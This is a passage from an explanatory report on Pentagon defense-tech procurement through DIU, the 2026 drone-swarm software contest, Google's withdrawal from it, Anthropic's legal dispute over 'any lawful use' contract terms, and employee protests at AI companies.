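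DIU signed 450 prototype agreements between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, and 62 of them, or about 14 percent, led to production. The Government Accountability Office's February 2025 audit of DIU also gives DIU's much higher success rate of 51 percent. That rate covers only projects that finished at least one prototype, and it counts a project as a success even if only one of several participating companies won a production contract. The 14 percent figure is probably more useful to a startup deciding whether to bid, though some of the remaining prototypes were still under way and could yet succeed.

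A prototype that works well may still not reach production. DIU officials told the auditors that the military office that wants a product may have trouble finding long-term money for it. DIU relied on its military partners to fund most of the prototype work, so it could not pay for production itself. Production contracts can also take years. Two companies finished prototypes of a small undersea vehicle for the Navy in 2019. One got a production contract in 2023, and the other was still waiting. Four years is a long time for a startup that has told its investors to expect military revenue. People in the business call this gap between prototype and production the valley of death.

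DIU officials considered a transition rate of about half to reflect a reasonable level of risk. They have a point, since an office that tried only sure successes would not be experimenting. But DIU also agreed with investors that the Pentagon was offering new companies too few production contracts.

### China, Ukraine and easier contracts

The Pentagon was looking for new suppliers well before Google's employees objected to Maven. Carter opened DIUx in 2015 partly because China and Russia were catching up, and his deputy, Robert Work, was already promoting a strategy of using AI and automation to stay ahead of them. Concern about China has lasted through several administrations, which explains why the Pentagon kept looking for this technology but not why investment nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

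The war in Ukraine, like the later fighting in Gaza and Iran, made the case for cheap drones and software much clearer. But it came too late to explain the early contracts. Anduril won its $967.6 million deal about five weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The war probably did more to increase later orders and persuade investors that orders would continue.

Pentagon buying also became easier. Spending through other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these agreements the default for much of the Pentagon's software buying, and an executive order the next month gave them preference more widely. Investors could also see from Palantir that a defense startup might make money. The company went public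 in 2020 and, according to the Bulletin, became profitable in 2022. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University who studies the industry, compares the current boom to the California Gold Rush and expects many of the startups to fail.

Government demand and easier contracting appear to be the main reasons defense-focused startups gained ground. The war in Ukraine seems to have sped up their growth, and investors responded to the government spending. The protests mattered much less. They led Google to leave one important program, but Google was not competing to sell interceptors or indoor drones, so its absence did little for most of Anduril's and Shield AI's sales. Palantir appears to have benefited most, because Maven became one of its most important products.

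### DIU 3.0 and Replicator

By 2023 DIU had concluded that proving a product could work was not enough. Its new plan, called DIU 3.0, was to concentrate on the military's most urgent problems and get successful products into use in large numbers, leaving smaller projects to other offices. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had DIU's director report directly to him again and approved the plan that August. Congress gave DIU and its sister organizations $983 million for fiscal 2024, up from $185 million the year before, and about $589 million of it was for getting products into the field.

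The first big test was Replicator, a Pentagon program launched in August 2023 to deliver new technology in large numbers within 24 months. It began with drones and uncrewed boats cheap enough to lose in battle. DIU chaired the group that ran the program and used its usual bidding process to look for small uncrewed boats in January 2024. That November it selected Anduril's Lattice software to help different kinds of drones work together even when their communications failed, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy* (2024). Replicator was meant to widen the military's choice of suppliers, but it also gave more work to Anduril, which was already doing well.

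The Government Accountability Office found that DIU could not tell whether the new approach was working. DIU had planned to set measurable goals by February 2024 but still had none that September. The auditors found that 85 percent of its awards between 2016 and 2023 missed its 90-day target, and that the average was about 172 days. DIU decided to keep the target as an ideal. The auditors recommended that DIU set measurable goals and collect the information needed to check whether it was meeting them, and DIU agreed.

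In 2026, West took over as director of DIU, and the office cut its technology priorities from seven to three. The shorter list is consistent with the 2023 plan to buy more of fewer things. It also leaves fewer openings for startups whose products fall outside the three.

### Who checks the contracts?

The Pentagon committed more than $16 billion to prototypes in fiscal 2024 through flexible contracts called other transaction agreements, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Pentagon did not know how many led to production. The department recorded $2 billion in other transaction agreements for production, but had no systematic way to identify ordinary contracts that followed a prototype. The problem extends well beyond DIU, which does count its own transitions from prototype to production. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the problem.

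Even officials who like other transaction agreements do not always want to use them for production. Of 18 weapons programs GAO examined, ten planned to switch to standard contracts for production, partly to see more of their suppliers' costs and avoid overpaying. Frank Kendall, who oversaw Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged the agreements in some cases but told the Bulletin that a badly written one makes it very hard to hold a contractor accountable.

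Critics also worry about who makes the decisions. Feinberg cofounded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts, and Michael Obadal, the under secretary of the Army, used to work at Anduril. Sankar has joined an Army unit for technology executives while remaining at Palantir. These ties don't prove that anyone steered a contract, and people who understand both software and the military are bound to have worked for some of these companies. But the ties do make openness more important, and the Pentagon has not always been open. In August 2026 Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir", which ordered up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027 without naming the products. *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who called such memos routine across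 many companies but declined to give another example.

The fear that the Pentagon will depend on a few suppliers is harder to judge. Ten recipients accounted for 57 percent of its spending through other transaction agreements from fiscal 2021 to 2024, but Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI were not among them. Four of the ten were organizations that pass most of the money on to their members, and another four were traditional contractors such as Lockheed Martin. Palantir's defenders can also point out that the Pentagon already depended on a few suppliers, and that newcomers give it more choice. After mergers that began in the 1990s, five large companies receive about a third of its contract spending.

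That argument is stronger for the market as a whole than for a particular product. Once 100,000 people have learned to use the Maven Smart System and the military has connected its data to it, replacing Palantir would be slow and expensive. The Army says its combined contract with the company saves the work of managing dozens of separate ones. That is surely true, but the contract also makes it easier to keep buying from Palantir than to try another company.

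Supporters of the new approach accept that some purchases will fail. Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon meant to take more risk in buying so that soldiers would face less in the field. The Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft employees had asked the company to abandon in 2019, shows how expensive failure can be. The Army gave Microsoft a production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, ran into hardware and software problems, and cut back the program. By 2025 it was planning a new competition for a different version. Pentagon officials told GAO that even a well-written agreement cannot make up for a badly planned purchase.

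## The return of the large AI companies, and the disputes of 2026

While Palantir and Anduril were winning larger orders, Google abandoned the promise it had made after the Maven protest by cutting the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a blog post citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

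Google won a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract in 2022 while the pledge was still in place, so the pledge had not kept the company from selling to the military. Removing the pledge mattered most for weapons work, which Google's managers could now accept or refuse case by case.

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to prototype AI agents, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot service built on Gemini, to all its personnel. In March 2026 Google added agents for jobs such as summarizing meeting notes and building budgets. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms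 in the last fiscal year, a small part of its budget of nearly $1 trillion.

### The drone swarm contest

DIU's main part in this return was a $100 million contest for software to control groups of drones. It ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a part of US Special Operations Command that Defense One (2026) calls essentially a rebranding of Replicator. Replicator had missed its August 2025 goal for delivering drones. The military also needed a way to fly them with fewer people, because Ukrainian units use one soldier per drone and American commanders can't spare that many.

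The software therefore had to let one person direct many vehicles of different makes. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch input into instructions for the machines. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, the warfare group's director, wanted commanders to describe the intended result, the timing and any limits in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also said the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system was doing and why.

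Companies could apply from January 13 to January 25, 2026. Those chosen would go through a series of increasingly difficult trials and be eliminated if they failed one. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, promised follow-on contracts to companies that performed and said of the rest that "we will move on". The later stages went well beyond steering, calling for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for work on everything from "launch to termination".

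All four of the AI companies with the 2025 contracts took an interest in the drone swarm contest. Google and Anthropic applied. xAI competed alongside its parent company, SpaceX, although Musk had once argued against making "new tools for killing people", as Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI supported two defense technology companies that the Pentagon had picked, one of which was Applied Intuition. Its models would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not fly the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Some defense officials wanted the same limit for every company, and told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behavior, The Decoder's *Musk's companies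 join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports.

Anthropic applied during its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The company decided that its proposal did not cross the limits it was defending, but the organizers did not select it.

This was a remarkable response for DIU. Eight years after Maven, a notice that was explicitly about directing weapons and stayed open for less than two weeks had attracted the country's best-known AI companies, and the organizers could turn one of them down. But the $100 million prize is much larger than DIU's usual awards, so the contest is weaker evidence of how those companies would respond to an ordinary DIU notice.

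### Why Google pulled out

The organizers also picked Google. On February 11, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, the company told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) first reported the withdrawal on April 28. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg had seen records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

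A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had decided "not to pursue a bid" so it could concentrate on work where its models were most effective. That wording is odd, because Google had already submitted a proposal and won a place. The spokesperson did not address questions about the ethics review, according to UAS Vision's repost of the Bloomberg report, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

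Both explanations could be partly true, since a company short of engineers might drop the project its reviewers liked least. The ethics review still looks more important, because Google would normally have checked whether it had the staff before it applied, and several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed to leave. But neither the records nor the reviewers' objections are public, and the decision may have had other causes even though it followed the review.

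The contest has no publicly named winner. On November 19 the Pentagon announced that it had "advanced" the program, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The officer who spoke for it came from an unmanned systems office that Hegseth had ordered created that summer, not from DIU. *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that results will come after the program ends.

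One possible winner is NODA AI, a startup that makes software for coordinating drones from different suppliers. *NODA AI's Phil Duong On Building Mission Command For Autonomous Forces* (Forisha, 2026) mentions a $100 million Pentagon award to the company for this kind of work. The amount matches the contest's, but DIU had expected to divide the money among several companies. NODA AI also has the same role in a separate Pentagon program, according to Intelligence Community News' *Booz Allen invests in NODA AI*, so the award may be unrelated to the contest.

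### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over contract terms. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose and gives the supplier no veto. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on February 26, according to the court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

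The Pentagon argued that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime or while preparing for war. This is a good argument, because laws passed by Congress already limit what the military may do, nobody elected Anthropic's executives, and a commander needs to know that a tool will be available when needed. The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law has not caught up with the technology. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Beatrice Nolan (2026) cites legal experts who say that the government can lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI, which would amount to mass surveillance in practice.

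On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", although the Pentagon could have simply bought from another company. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover contractors' use of Claude on Pentagon work.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk covered by a 2018 law.

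On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

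OpenAI signed its own agreement hours after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" terms while stating limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

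### Google's classified agreement

On April 28, Google confirmed its own agreement, which lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar language. Bloomberg reported the same day that Google had left the drone contest. Google had left eleven weeks earlier, although The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* places both events on the same day.

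The contract includes wording that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Fortune that this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon. Google has no veto over lawful operations, and the government can ask it to adjust the model's safety settings. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, reads the terms as requiring Google to remove safeguards that block a lawful use. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee on domestic surveillance, but noted that OpenAI had published less of its contract and that other parts might undermine the guarantee.

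Google's spokesperson defended the agreement by saying it gave the Pentagon access to existing models and did not involve building special ones. By that reasoning, Google could sell Gemini to the military and still decline to build software for directing drone swarms. The distinction is clear enough when Google signs a contract but much weaker once the model is running, because staff on a classified network could use Gemini to help plan a drone attack and Google would have no way of knowing.

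On April 27, the day before Google confirmed the deal, more than 580 employees sent Sundar Pichai a letter asking the company to reject all classified work. Their main reason was that Google could not see what happened on networks cut off from the public internet. More than 20 of the signers were directors or vice presidents, and a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue.

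The April letter came more than two months after Google left the drone contest, so it cannot have caused the withdrawal. In February, about 800 Google employees and 100 OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits. That letter was probably too late as well, because the dispute over those limits peaked only in the last week of the month. More than 100 DeepMind employees also signed an internal letter against using their research for weapons. The Next Web does not date it, so it may have come before the withdrawal, but there is no evidence that it influenced the reviewers.

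### Why employees had less leverage

About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations helped persuade Google to leave Maven in 2018, but about 1,000 signatures did not stop the classified agreement in 2026. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, points to the layoffs and says companies also think AI may replace engineers. If so, Google has much less reason to fear trouble recruiting, which probably influenced its decision in 2018.

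The job market can't be the whole explanation. The April signers included senior DeepMind researchers, presumably among the hardest Google employees to replace, and the company went ahead anyway. The drone contest doesn't fit this explanation well either, because Google pulled out with no known threat of resignations, and the only employees whose reactions Bloomberg described wanted to stay in.

It has also become harder for employees to organize. Laura Nolan said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She had left by then, so she may have heard this from former colleagues, but the DeepMind researcher described a similar problem. Many staff did not know about the classified agreement because Google had never clearly announced it. Even fewer may have known about the contest entry. That could explain why nobody protested against it, but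 it would not explain why Google withdrew.

Rival suppliers explain less than they first appear to. Google had rivals in 2018 too, and other companies, most importantly Palantir, carried on the Maven work after Google left. Rivals made it easier for Google to leave the contest, since the Pentagon still had OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. By April, however, saying no had become riskier. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms, and Google's managers could tell employees that a refusal carried serious legal and business risks. That example did not yet exist on February 11, almost two weeks before Hegseth gave Anthropic his deadline. Dropping out of a voluntary contest was also less provocative than rejecting terms the Pentagon wanted from every AI supplier.

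The best explanation for the difference between Google's two decisions is probably that Gemini is a general-purpose product. Maven and the drone contest were each a single project, so employees or reviewers could look at what the military wanted to build and object to it. An agreement to supply Gemini covers both meeting notes and mission planning, so there may be no particular weapon to refuse. Companies can still disagree about a specific project. Anthropic thought the contest was compatible with its limits, while OpenAI was willing to translate the commands but not to fly the drones.

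Classification makes it harder for employees to object to how their work is used. Secrecy was already a problem in 2018, but Google's engineers knew what they were building. The people who make Gemini may never learn what it is used for on a classified network. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its terms "shameful". Unlike the Maven protesters, he could not point to a specific use of the technology, so he could object only to the contract.

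The drone contest was easier to judge because DIU had, as usual, published a description of the software it wanted. A company's reviewers are therefore more likely to turn down a DIU project than a general license for a model, even if the license ends up supporting the same kind of military operation.
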